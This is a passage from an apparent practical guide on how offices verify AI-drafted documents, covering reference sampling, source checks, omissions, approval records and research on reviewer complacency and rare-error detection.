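A reviewer with little time may want to check only some of the references. Suppose six of 67 are false, as in the South African policy, and the reviewer picks 15 at random. The chance that all 15 are sound is 61/67 × 60/66 × … × 47/53, or about 20%, so the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one false reference.

| References checked | Chance of finding at least one of the six | Chance of finding all six |
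|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 0.005% |
| 26 | 95% | 0.2% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 16% |
| 66 | 100% | 91% |
| 67 | 100% | 100% |

On average, the sample of 15 would include 1.3 of the six false references. If the reviewer corrected those and released the policy, four or five would remain.

A sample can therefore be enough to reject a draft but not to approve one. A single invented reference shows that nobody verified the list properly, so the draft should go back for a check of every entry. A sample with no errors is much weaker evidence that the list is sound. If only two of the 67 references were false, a sample of 15 would miss both 60% of the time. In ENISA's longer report, 15 footnotes chosen at random would have included an incorrect one only 56% of the time, and the reviewer would have needed to check 53 to raise that chance to 95%.

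Checking all 67 references in the South African policy at three minutes each would have taken less than three and a half hours. The department had started work on the policy in 2024, so it could have found the time. Sampling makes more sense for large batches of routine letters.

### Confirming that the source supports the statement

A draft may cite a real source that does not support its claim. Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, describes a dispute in British Columbia in which a man representing himself relied on six sections of the Strata Property Act, a law on shared buildings. All six exist, but none said what he claimed. In an Ontario case, a party attributed a quotation to a real Supreme Court judgment that did not contain it. Software can catch an invented quotation, but a reviewer has to read the section of law to check a paraphrase of it.

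The pool paragraph relies on a letter from Eastfield's manager, which says, "We would consider taking the lessons if we can recruit two more instructors." The AI draft turned this into an agreement to take the lessons. A reviewer in a hurry could easily miss the difference, because the letter is about the lessons and has a friendly tone.

Summaries can easily lose conditions. *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (Divergent Options, 2026), by the independent researcher Andreas Ehstand, gives an invented example in which a supply contract allows delivery dates to move "only with written approval of the contracting authority", but the AI summary states that they "may be adjusted". Ehstand suggests that a second person compare conditions, exceptions, approval powers and delivery obligations directly with the source, at least in the most valuable contracts. This is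 a good use of limited time, though he acknowledges that errors elsewhere in the document would get no extra check.

The source itself may also be false, and an ordinary check can miss this. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a father's appeal of a Nova Scotia ruling on parenting time and child support, AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's signature. The father had given several AI tools access to the case files on his computer, and he claimed that they had copied the certification from a genuine transcript without his knowledge, according to *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026).

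The father's written argument referred to the transcript 24 times. Someone who checked those references only against the transcript he had filed could have found that they all matched. The independent transcript that the mother's lawyer ordered exposed the 39 discrepancies. Gardiner Roberts' *Litigant's Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026) recounts that his version contained testimony that was inaccurate or had never been given, and left out whole exchanges with the judge.

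The judge called this "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and dismissed the appeal. LIANS's *AI Assisted Court Materials and Self Reps* quotes her as writing that the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record if the mother's lawyer had not been diligent. She considered the father's reasons immaterial, so the case does not show how the false certification came about.

Even a genuine certificate does not guarantee accuracy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an Indiana appeal court criticised an official transcript that attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court. The court suspected AI because of the kinds of error, but did not establish that anyone had used it.

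Reviewers cannot obtain every source twice, but they should when a decision depends on a document that came from someone with an interest in the result, or that an AI system transcribed, translated or summarised. For the swimming lessons, calling Eastfield on a number from its own website would be enough.

### Recalculating the numbers

Five years at £200,000 is £1 million. Subtracting £150,000 leaves £850,000, not the £950,000 in the draft. The reviewer should do this calculation with figures from the budget and the memo, because the arithmetic in a draft can be correct even if the AI misread a figure.

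The words around a number need checking as well. News24 found "at least six" invented references in the South African policy, while Malatsi said in Parliament that there were "up to a maximum of six". A summary that reports "six" leaves out this disagreement.

Percentages can mislead in a similar way. At least six of South Africa's 67 references (9%) were invented, while 26 of ENISA's 492 footnotes (5%) were incorrect, and some of those might have pointed to real documents. The two rates therefore do not show that South Africa's references were nearly twice as bad as ENISA's. A reviewer who finds two rates side by side in a draft should check that both count the same thing.

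### Reading for what the draft omits

The council's file on the pool also contains a grant agreement with a sports charity that helped to pay for new changing rooms. The council must repay £300,000 if the pool closes before April of next year. The AI draft does not mention the agreement, so the paragraph would still give the wrong saving even if the reviewer corrected the sentence about Eastfield, fixed the sum and opened every cited source.

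To find this kind of error, the reviewer has to start from the file instead of the draft. The reviewer can list every document in the file, cross off those the draft cites and open the rest. This takes a few minutes if the file has 14 documents. With 1,200 replies it would take far too long, so the reviewer has to search them and read a sample.

The file may also be incomplete, so before reading the draft, the reviewer should write down what could change its conclusion, such as contracts, legal duties, repayments and people with no alternative. A reviewer who asks "Does anyone have to be paid if the pool closes?" would look for the grant agreement, and make a phone call if it was missing from the file.

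*JMOR Properties*, the Florida case in which a lawyer said he had filed the wrong draft, is a real example of such an omission. The lawyer wanted an appeal court to review an order that had cancelled a default, which is a formal entry that a party failed to respond in time. In his petition, he claimed that the court had often reviewed such orders, and he cited a case that does not exist. But the court had no power to review them, and this had been settled law since at least 1979.

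In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal demanded an explanation from the lawyer, who sent the corrected version that he said he had meant to file. The court noted that this version still cited none of the controlling law, and it listed the 1979 decision and six later ones against his position.

So even if the right version had reached the court, it would have misled a reader about the law. The lawyer had apparently checked the cases the AI gave him without asking whether other cases contradicted them. The court wrote that any competent research, with or without AI, should have found those contrary cases. Searching for "can this court review an order cancelling a default?" would have been more useful than checking the citations again.

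### Examining inferences and recommendations

Once the facts are right, the reviewer can ask whether the conclusions still follow from them. In the pool paragraph, the grant changes the best date for closure:

| Option | Saving over five years |
|---|---|
| Close this April, as drafted | £950,000 |
| Close this April, with the sum corrected | £850,000 |
| Close this April and repay the grant | £550,000 |
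| Close next April, with no repayment | £650,000 |

If the council wants to save as much as possible, waiting a year is better by £100,000. A reviewer who only replaced £950,000 with £550,000 would leave in place a recommendation that the new figure does not support.

The reviewer should also check whether any official made the recommendation in the sentence "Officials recommend closing the pool in April." If none did, the AI system invented it, and the reviewer should delete it. If an official did make it, that person should see the corrected figures and reconsider it. The council still decides whether to close the pool.

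The same test would have helped the South African department, which claimed that the false references did not affect the substance of its policy. It could have supported that claim by listing each invented source with the proposals that relied on it. Any proposal with other evidence could have stayed, and the rest would have needed new evidence or an open statement that they were political choices. Without such a list, the public had no way to tell which proposals had other evidence.

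### Recording which checks took place

In Divergent Options, Ehstand proposes a short record of what a signature represents. It would name the version, what the reviewer checked and against which source, the decision and its alternatives, and who released the document and under what authority. A review that consisted only of reading the text would be recorded as "observed only". The categories come from Ehstand's own proposal to an internet standards body, which has not adopted it.

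For the invented paragraph, a record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version checked | Pool report, version 3 |
| Existence | Opened the budget, the personnel memo and the Eastfield letter |
| Support | The letter has "would consider … if we can recruit", not "has agreed". Corrected |
| Numbers | £950,000 should be £850,000 before the grant. Corrected |
| Omissions | Listed all 14 documents in the file. The draft left out the grant agreement. Added |
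| Recommendation | Returned to the head of leisure services, who changed the date to next April |
| Not checked | Whether the £150,000 for staff contracts is still up to date |
| Approved for release | Version 4, after a check of every changed sentence |

The last two entries are easy to forget. A note of what nobody checked lets the responsible official decide whether the gap matters. The corrected sentences need checking too, because a correction can introduce a new mistake.

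Ehstand warns that reviewers may tick "checked" by default, and that a record cannot prove that a check happened or was done well. Asking reviewers for the words or page that settled each point would make the form harder to fill in without opening the source. This also takes longer, so an office should require the full record for important statements but not for every sentence of a routine letter. The Alberta court similarly said that lawyers must plan for the time needed to verify AI-generated citations.

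Anyone who signs a court filing in Florida now represents that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* dates this rule change to 28 May 2026. The Florida Supreme Court also authorised sanctions for filings that break the rule. A ministry could give its reviewers' signatures a similar meaning.

A filing could meet that wording, however, and still leave out every case on the other side. In *JMOR*, the appeal court had to rely on the lawyer's separate duty of competence to deal with the missing law. An office that copies the Florida wording should add that the signer has looked for important omissions.

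### Releasing the checked version and no other

The *JMOR* lawyer said he had mistakenly worked from the AI's first draft while making his final edits. The court did not accept this as an excuse for failing to verify the citations in his filing and referred him to the Florida Bar, which disciplines lawyers. He promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the correct draft. That still depends on the same person paying attention at the same busy moment, so where possible software should check that the submitted draft matches the checked one.

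A program can calculate a fingerprint, a short string of letters and digits, from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one comma gives a different one. Version-bound approval can then work as follows:

1. The office converts the document to the format in which it will publish it.
2. The responsible official approves that file, and the system stores its fingerprint with the approval.
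3. Just before release, the system calculates the fingerprint again and blocks the file if it differs.
4. After release, someone downloads the published file and repeats the comparison, in case of a mistake during the upload.

The document has to be converted to PDF before approval because the conversion changes its fingerprint even if every word stays the same. Late edits also need a new approval, which will annoy people who find a typing error shortly before the deadline. Showing the official what changed can reduce the work, since a corrected comma takes only seconds to approve.

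EU law already applies this principle to electronic signatures. Under Article 26 of Regulation 910/2014, an "advanced" electronic signature must make any later change to the signed data detectable. An office that uses such signatures may already have the technology it needs. The signature proves only that the file has not changed since it was signed, so it does not stop an official from signing and releasing a bad draft.

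A small office can manage without special software. It can keep the approved file in a folder that only one person can change, mark older versions as superseded and have a second person open the file before it goes out.

### Keeping the first draft

An office that keeps only the final document cannot later show what the AI wrote and what people changed. It can if it also keeps the first draft, the instructions used to produce it, the trace and the record of checks. These records would also help an investigator find out whether a false reference came from the AI system, a consultant or an official who added it later.

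US federal agencies must keep some preliminary drafts as records under 36 CFR 1222.12, a general rule that predates language models. It covers drafts that staff other than the creator received for official purposes, such as comment or approval, and that contain unique information that helps explain the agency's decisions. An AI draft with a reviewer's substantive comments would probably qualify. A draft that one official generated, rewrote and never showed to anyone might not, although it could be the best evidence of who chose a fee or a distance.

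The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Most document drafting falls outside this duty, and six months may be too short anyway, since people can challenge a decision or start an inquiry much later.

A simple office rule would be to keep the first AI draft and the record of checks for as long as the final document. One reason to make exceptions is that prompts and traces can contain personal data that the office should delete sooner. Complete traces also take up space, and officials may write less freely if they expect a journalist to read their prompts. This last concern is weaker for a published regulation than for early policy thinking, because the public has a strong interest in knowing where its rules came from.

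### Disclosing the use of AI

Reviewers need to know about AI use before a document is published. Malatsi told Parliament of "non-disclosure around the use of AI" in the South African policy, especially in its references. A reviewer who believes that a colleague compiled a reference list from actual papers may reasonably check only its format. Every draft should therefore come with a note on which parts an AI system wrote, searched for or summarised.

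Rules on disclosing AI use vary widely. British Columbia's Provincial Court asks people to answer truthfully if a judge asks how they used AI. Some other Canadian courts require a certificate or a disclosure, while others only recommend verification, according to Osler's *Artificial advocacy*. For government contracts, iAfrica reports that after the Newfoundland and Labrador case, Canadian authorities began requiring bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". This lets the buyer plan its checks before the report arrives.

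Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires an organisation to disclose that AI generated or altered a text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that publishes an AI-drafted report without a label may therefore have to show that someone really reviewed it, and a record of the checks would be much better evidence than a signature.

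A notice on every page that "AI may have assisted with this document" would soon become meaningless, and some readers would distrust text that officials had carefully checked. Failing to disclose AI use can do more damage if it comes out later, as it did in Kingsland. A specific notice avoids most of these problems. For the pool report, it could read: "An AI system drafted sections 2 and 4. Officials checked every reference and figure in them and read 300 of the 1,200 replies in full."

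## Keeping reviewers from accepting drafts too easily

A notice that officials checked every reference is accurate only if the reviewer checked the last source as carefully as the first. Automation complacency makes that less likely after a long run of sources without problems.

### Attention divided among tasks

Aviation researchers began to study this problem when pilots went from flying aircraft by hand to supervising automatic systems. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They overlooked many of its failures, especially when its reliability had stayed constant. They caught nearly all of the failures when watching the gauges was their only job.

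Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals. They treat complacency and bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both.

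A reviewer who also has two briefings to write and a full inbox is in much the same position as those volunteers. Only the AI draft already looks finished, so the reviewer concentrates on the other tasks. This is often a sensible way to divide a day, and it causes problems only when the draft is wrong.

Automation bias can lead a person to follow incorrect advice, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit computer code, takes this distinction from research on people. An office that installs a tool to highlight doubtful sentences should expect reviewers to miss some problems elsewhere, since they will be tempted to check the highlighted sentences and skim the rest.

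### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss errors because they are worse at finding things that seldom appear, even when those things are just as visible. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported this effect and warned that it could matter for baggage screening and mammograms, and later studies found it in both.

| What people searched for | Missed when half the images had one | Missed when few did |
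|---|---|---|
| Objects in cluttered pictures | 7% | 30% (1% of images had one) |
| Weapons in X-rays of bags | About 20% | 40–45% (2% of images had one) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% | 30% (routine screening) |

The figures in the first row come from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper that looks back at the original experiment. The second row is an example Jeremy Wolfe gave in a talk, as reported by WBUR (2011). In his example, a typical searcher missed about four of 20 weapons in a pile of 40 bags, and eight or nine of the same 20 in a pile of 1,000.

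The mammogram study is the most relevant to professional reviewers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. The miss rates in the table come from a trade report on the study, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. That session also differed from a normal working day in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole gap in miss rates.

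Researchers think that people stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* calls this a low "quitting threshold", meaning the searcher inspects less of the image before answering that nothing is there. Habit may also play a part. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people get used to giving the same answer and give it too quickly. People often catch such slips if they can correct their last answer, so review software should let reviewers withdraw an approval within a few minutes of giving it.

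People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who corrects a wrong percentage every week could become very good at catching wrong percentages and still miss the one summary a year that leaves out a whole group of people.

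The visual studies suggest that reviewers will spend less time checking when errors are rare, but the miss rates in those studies can't be used to predict how often document reviewers will miss errors. Reading a report is different from scanning an X-ray, because a wrong number is in plain view and the reviewer misses the error by not opening the source.

### What one error in 50 teaches a reviewer

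Suppose an AI system produces drafts with 500 checkable statements in total, of which ten are wrong. Checking a statement takes two minutes and always catches an error. The reviewer then spends an average of 100 minutes per error found. There is a 36% chance that 50 checks in a row find no errors, and a 13% chance that 100 do.

A reviewer who starts to skip checks finds fewer errors, and nobody reports the ones that got through. The system therefore seems to improve.

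| Share of statements checked | Time spent | Errors found | Errors released | Error rate as the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 h 40 min | 10 | 0 | 1 in 50 |
| Half | 8 h 20 min | 5 | 5 | 1 in 100 |
| One in five | 3 h 20 min | 2 | 8 | 1 in 250 |

The last column shows the number of errors found divided by all 500 statements, including those not checked, as a reviewer might estimate the error rate from memory. Someone who checks one statement in five would conclude that the error rate is a fifth of what it is, and this seems to justify checking even less.

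The office also has more reason to check everything than the reviewer does. If each error wastes two hours of other people's time, as in the earlier example of the 400 letters, 100 minutes of checking prevents 120 minutes of waste, so checking everything is narrowly worthwhile for the office. But the reviewer spends the 100 minutes, and the people who save the 120 won't know about it.

More accurate systems make this harder. With one error in 200 statements, the reviewer spends 400 minutes for each error found. But the 500 statements would contain only two or three errors, so even a reviewer who checked nothing would release fewer errors than the reviewer in the table who checks one statement in five. A better system can therefore improve the published documents while the review gets worse. The remaining risk is that one of those two or three errors is serious.

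### Six experiments on accepting AI-written text

For *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in total. Each participant played an employee, read background information and then checked AI output that contradicted it or left something out.

| Output to check | What the AI got wrong | What else Le and Kunz varied |
|---|---|---|
| Four social media posts for a clothes shop | Two of the posts misstated the opening hours or the delivery offer | – |
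| Summary of customer feedback | Customers liked the choice of colours (none had mentioned colours) | – |
| Email advertising a car sale | An online-only offer also applied in the showroom | – |
| Report on a refund request | Left out the customer's missing charger | Complexity and workload |
| Appointments at a clinic | Left out the doctor's break | Whether colleagues depended on the work |
| Letter about a warranty claim | Blamed the customer's power supply, although tests pointed to a possible defect | Whether the firm judged staff by procedure or by results |

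In every experiment, Le and Kunz told some participants that they were responsible for verifying the output thoroughly, and others that a basic check was enough. In the first experiment, for example, the participants responsible for thorough verification also had to justify their decisions to a manager.

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable reported more complacency. Where Le and Kunz analysed the decision to accept or reject, more complacent people accepted false output more often. The experiment on customer feedback, with 160 retail workers, is the closest to a consultation summary. In that experiment, each extra point of complacency went with about 70% higher odds of accepting the false summary. In the experiment with the posts, complacency made no clear difference to how people judged the two accurate posts, so the less complacent participants were not simply rejecting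 everything.

In the refund experiment, low accountability was clearly associated with complacency only among people who had both a complicated procedure to follow and several urgent tasks waiting. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's account of divided attention.

The evidence on accountability is weaker than it first appears. Participants rated their own complacency, and people who know they skimmed will both report skimming and approve false text, whatever made them skim. After allowing for complacency, Le and Kunz found no significant direct effect of accountability on the decision to accept or reject. The indirect effect was small. Among the retail workers, feeling one point less accountable raised the odds of accepting the false summary by about 12% through complacency. The analyses also seem to use how accountable people said they felt rather than which instructions they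 received, and people who are careful by nature may feel more accountable.

In a later article, Kunz and Le call the absence of accountability the main cause of complacency, a stronger claim than these results support. The experiments also could not show how complacency develops over months of good drafts, because each was a short exercise in which at least half of the output was wrong. A reviewer in an office may go for days without seeing an error.

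### The European Commission's study of 1,411 professionals

Not every study finds that people trust AI too much. Researchers at the European Commission recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how the experiment worked:

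1. First, 528 other people played the applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, and decided how much of a loan to repay.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" model ignored both.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with the grades of one of the models. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

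The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

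The discriminatory AI still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men and disadvantaged Italian applicants. The researchers had warned them that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, because people still passed on part of the system's bias even though they had been warned about the system, could overrule it and often ignored it. An office that tracks how often reviewers change AI drafts should therefore not take a high rate as proof that they change the right things.

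The study's task differed from document review, however. The professionals had to predict how applicants would perform, which they could not look up in a source, and they made the decision themselves, whereas a reviewer often reacts to text that somebody else will approve. Thirteen of them later took part in interviews and workshops, where participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, both of which could help most document reviewers.

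Colorado's benefits adjudicators are closer to document reviewers, and they too edited most of what the AI gave them, although they worked under unusually good conditions. The risk of complacency depends on working conditions, and an office should not assume that all its reviewers are complacent.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who have already reached their own judgement will notice when the AI's differs. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that assesses documents such as grant proposals against set criteria, and requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences and gives the AI's reasons for each criterion, with excerpts from the document.

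DOCUEVAL's designers demonstrated the tool on a single research paper and did not test whether the rule improves judgement. There is better evidence for the general idea. According to *Trusting the Tool*, research has found that people over-rely less on AI recommendations when they have to decide before seeing them.

Under this rule the AI saves the reviewer no time, because the reviewer still does the whole evaluation. A second opinion may justify that effort for a panel scoring bids for a large contract. But DOCUEVAL assesses documents that already exist. If an office applied the rule literally to drafting, the reviewer would have to write the report before reading the AI's version.

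### Interfaces that force a choice

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a procedural step or screen feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and co-authors found that such functions reduced overreliance on AI recommendations.

A drafting office could use a lighter version of DOCUEVAL's approach. The software could hide the key figures in a draft, so that the reviewer sees "___ people opposed the closure" beside the file of replies and has to fill in the number. It would then reveal the AI's number and highlight any difference. This forces the reviewer to look at the source, whereas they could tick an ordinary "checked" box from memory. It takes a few minutes per figure and works only for statements with a definite answer. Reviewers will also find it irritating, so the office should limit it to the five or six most important figures.

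A timer that locks the "approve" button for 30 seconds is easier to add but probably much less useful. Reviewers can do something else while they wait, such as answer email. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that forcing people to answer more slowly in visual search did not help them find rare targets.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can make overreliance worse, because a reason that sounds good is easy to accept. But according to *Trusting the Tool*, Vasconcelos and co-authors found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

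The example of one error in 50 shows why this could work. If a link to the exact passage cuts a check from two minutes to 30 seconds, the reviewer finds an error every 25 minutes on average, instead of every 100. Checking all 500 statements takes just over four hours, so the reviewer has much less reason to skip any. An AI's explanation of why its figure is reliable doesn't shorten the check and gives the reviewer more to read.

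The office has to pay to build and maintain the links. Reviewers may also become more confident without becoming more accurate, as they did in the tests of evidence displays.

### Training

Most organisations start with training, such as the Pentagon's hour-long course, because it is easy to buy and record. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher explains that people have little voluntary control over how they search for rare things, and telling themselves the search is important is not enough.

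Courses are still useful because reviewers who do not know that a draft can misreport a source will not check for it, and they cannot use the evidence panel if they do not know where it is. Courses teach reviewers these things, but do not keep them attentive in the third month.

Practice with quick feedback has better support. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. An office could copy this with a weekly half-hour session in which reviewers check 20 old statements, half of them wrong, and see the answer after each one. This would take a team of 13 six and a half hours a week in total.

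The bursts also led to more false alarms, so reviewers might query more correct sentences. A complete cure is unlikely, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper, still calls the effect particularly stubborn. The 2025 paper on motivation reports that people motivated by the task itself are less prone to the effect. This is a reason to tell reviewers what happened because of an error they caught, which takes almost no effort.

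### Rotation

Kunz and Le suggest rotating oversight duties in demanding work, much as Naito recommended changing tasks regularly. However, their experiments did not test rotation, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

Rotating reviewers between subjects does not make errors more common, so a reviewer who moves from housing letters to transport letters will still find that checking seldom turns up a mistake. The reviewer will also know less about transport and may miss a wrong rule that a specialist would spot at once. Rotating people between reviewing and drafting seems more promising. An official who answers some letters without AI each week has to consult the policy, and so stays able to recognise a wrong answer.

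### A second reviewer

Suppose a draft of 500 statements contains ten errors, and each reviewer misses four of them on average. If the reviewers miss errors independently, two together miss an average of 1.6, so the second finds 2.4 that the first did not. At two minutes per statement, the second review takes about seven hours for each additional error found. This is too much for ordinary letters but reasonable for a regulation that could wrongly cost people money.

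Two reviewers are seldom independent, because each may rely on the other and both start from the same AI draft. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in visual search. In Le and Kunz's clinic experiment, complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output when they believed their work was closely tied to their colleagues', but complacency made no clear difference when they worked alone.

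Having two reviewers read each draft separately may work better than inserting test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people screen each image. An office that pays for a second reviewer should therefore hide the first reviewer's notes until both have finished. It could also have one reviewer check the draft against its sources while the other starts from the file and looks for what the draft omits. They would then be less likely to make the same mistake, and neither could assume that the other had done the work.

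### Personal accountability

According to the theory behind Le and Kunz's experiments, people check more carefully if they expect to explain themselves. What they have to explain also matters. In the warranty experiment, complacent people were more inclined to trust the wrong letter if the firm judged them on following the procedure, but complacency made no significant difference if the firm judged them on the result.

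This is awkward for any office with a checklist, including one that follows the nine steps for checking a draft. If a manager looks only at whether every box is ticked, the reviewer has good reason to tick every box. The office can keep the checklist but look at whether the approved statements are correct. Each month, a colleague could recheck ten statements that a reviewer had approved and go through any errors with that person. This would take two minutes per statement and a short conversation, and the reviewer would learn about errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Planting known errors in drafts would measure more precisely how often reviewers miss them.

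Accountability for results can also do harm if it turns reviewers into the scapegoats that Ben Green warned about. Reviewers who fear blame may protect themselves by rejecting sound drafts or rewriting them by hand. The office should first make sure the workload is realistic, capping cases if necessary. It should treat an occasional missed error as information about the process, but hold reviewers accountable if they repeatedly approve statements without opening the source.

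### When the reviewer has only the draft

Many reviewers receive a finished draft and a deadline. They cannot redesign the screen, hire a second reviewer or change the rota, and they did not see how the AI system selected its sources. Links to evidence help if the office has already built them, and accountability helps if somebody later rechecks the work. Forming a judgment before reading the draft is the one remedy that reviewers can start on their own, as long as they write a short list of what the document should contain instead of a full evaluation.

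Suppose an AI system has drafted a ministry's report to parliament on the first year of a scheme that pays for home insulation. Before opening the draft, the reviewer reads parliament's request and spends ten minutes listing the main points she expects, with a rough answer for each. Her list is in the first column below.

| Expected | In the AI draft | What she finds when she checks |
|---|---|---|
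| About 8,000 homes insulated, below the target of 10,000 | "The scheme supported 9,600 homes" | 9,600 applications were approved, but builders had finished only 8,140 homes |
| Cost per home above the estimate of £2,000 | £2,300 | The accounts confirm it |
| Few tenants benefited | Nothing | Only landlords could apply, and tenants lived in 6% of the homes |
| Complaints about damp last winter | "91% of households were satisfied" | The survey took place in September, before anyone turned on the heating |
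| – | "The scheme created 400 jobs" | A trade association estimated this before the scheme began |

The figures of 9,600 and 91% match their sources, so a reviewer who only compared sentences with sources could have approved them. The list prompted her to ask what the figures measured. It also led her to notice the missing tenants, which she would not have done from any sentence in the draft.

She gained most from writing down answers as well as topics. If the first line had been just "number of homes", the 9,600 would have matched it. Because she had written "about 8,000", she saw a mismatch and wanted to know why. A rough guess is enough, and if it is wrong, the reviewer loses only the time it takes to open the source.

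Points that agree with the list also need checking. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. The reviewer expected a high cost per home and the draft gave one, so she might not open the accounts to check it. But she and the AI system could both have taken the figure from the same mistaken news story.

The list also cannot include what the reviewer doesn't know. She had nothing on jobs, so she marked that claim as unexpected and opened its source. If she had never heard about the damp, she might have accepted the 91%. Asking someone who deals with the public for two more points is a quick way to reduce this risk. A person who answers the scheme's telephone would probably have mentioned the damp first. Asking an AI system for the list would be even quicker, but its list could have the same gaps as the draft.

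The reviewer should save the list of expected points, with the date and time, before opening the draft, and keep it with the record of checks. Otherwise the reviewer may be tempted to add points after seeing them in the draft. If an auditor later finds a list of five expected points, two of them wrong and one missing from the draft, that is fairly good evidence that the reviewer thought about the document before approving it.

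For a letter, the list can be a single line. The reviewer reads what the person asked and writes the expected answer, such as "refuse, can appeal until 14 May", before opening the AI's reply. At 30 seconds per letter, this would take the office with 400 letters a day three hours and 20 minutes daily. The check is worth that time for letters about benefits and deadlines, but not for letters about library hours.

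## Testing whether review catches errors

A saved list of expected points can show that a reviewer thought about a document, but not how many errors the reviewer missed. Offices normally count only the errors that somebody found. To measure what reviewers miss, an office has to know how many errors the documents contained before review.

### Approval rates and edit rates

Most review software already records how many drafts reviewers approve. Suppose two offices each review 100 drafts and approve 90 of them:

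| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 12 | 40 |
| Drafts returned | 10 | 10 |
| Returned drafts that had an error | 10 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of faulty drafts caught | 83% | 15% |

The approval rate is the same, but Office B releases 34 faulty drafts and Office A releases two.

Edit rates have a similar problem. Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients often measure how much doctors change a draft, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, but a doctor can improve the tone of a reply and leave a dangerous mistake in it. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and co-authors in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of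 the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. This suggests that roughly three in ten edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, Medical Economics reports, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. This is better than counting edits because missed errors are in the approved drafts, though the auditor can miss them too.

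### Choosing realistic errors

A seeded error is a known error that an office places in a test draft to see whether reviewers find it. The detection rate is the share of errors in a draft that reviewers find.

Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way for decades. In 1998, three researchers added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each test paper contained nine major errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of them, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The trial also tested training for reviewers. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes from the research that such training may slightly improve error detection. An office can use seeded drafts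 to test whether its own training does any better.

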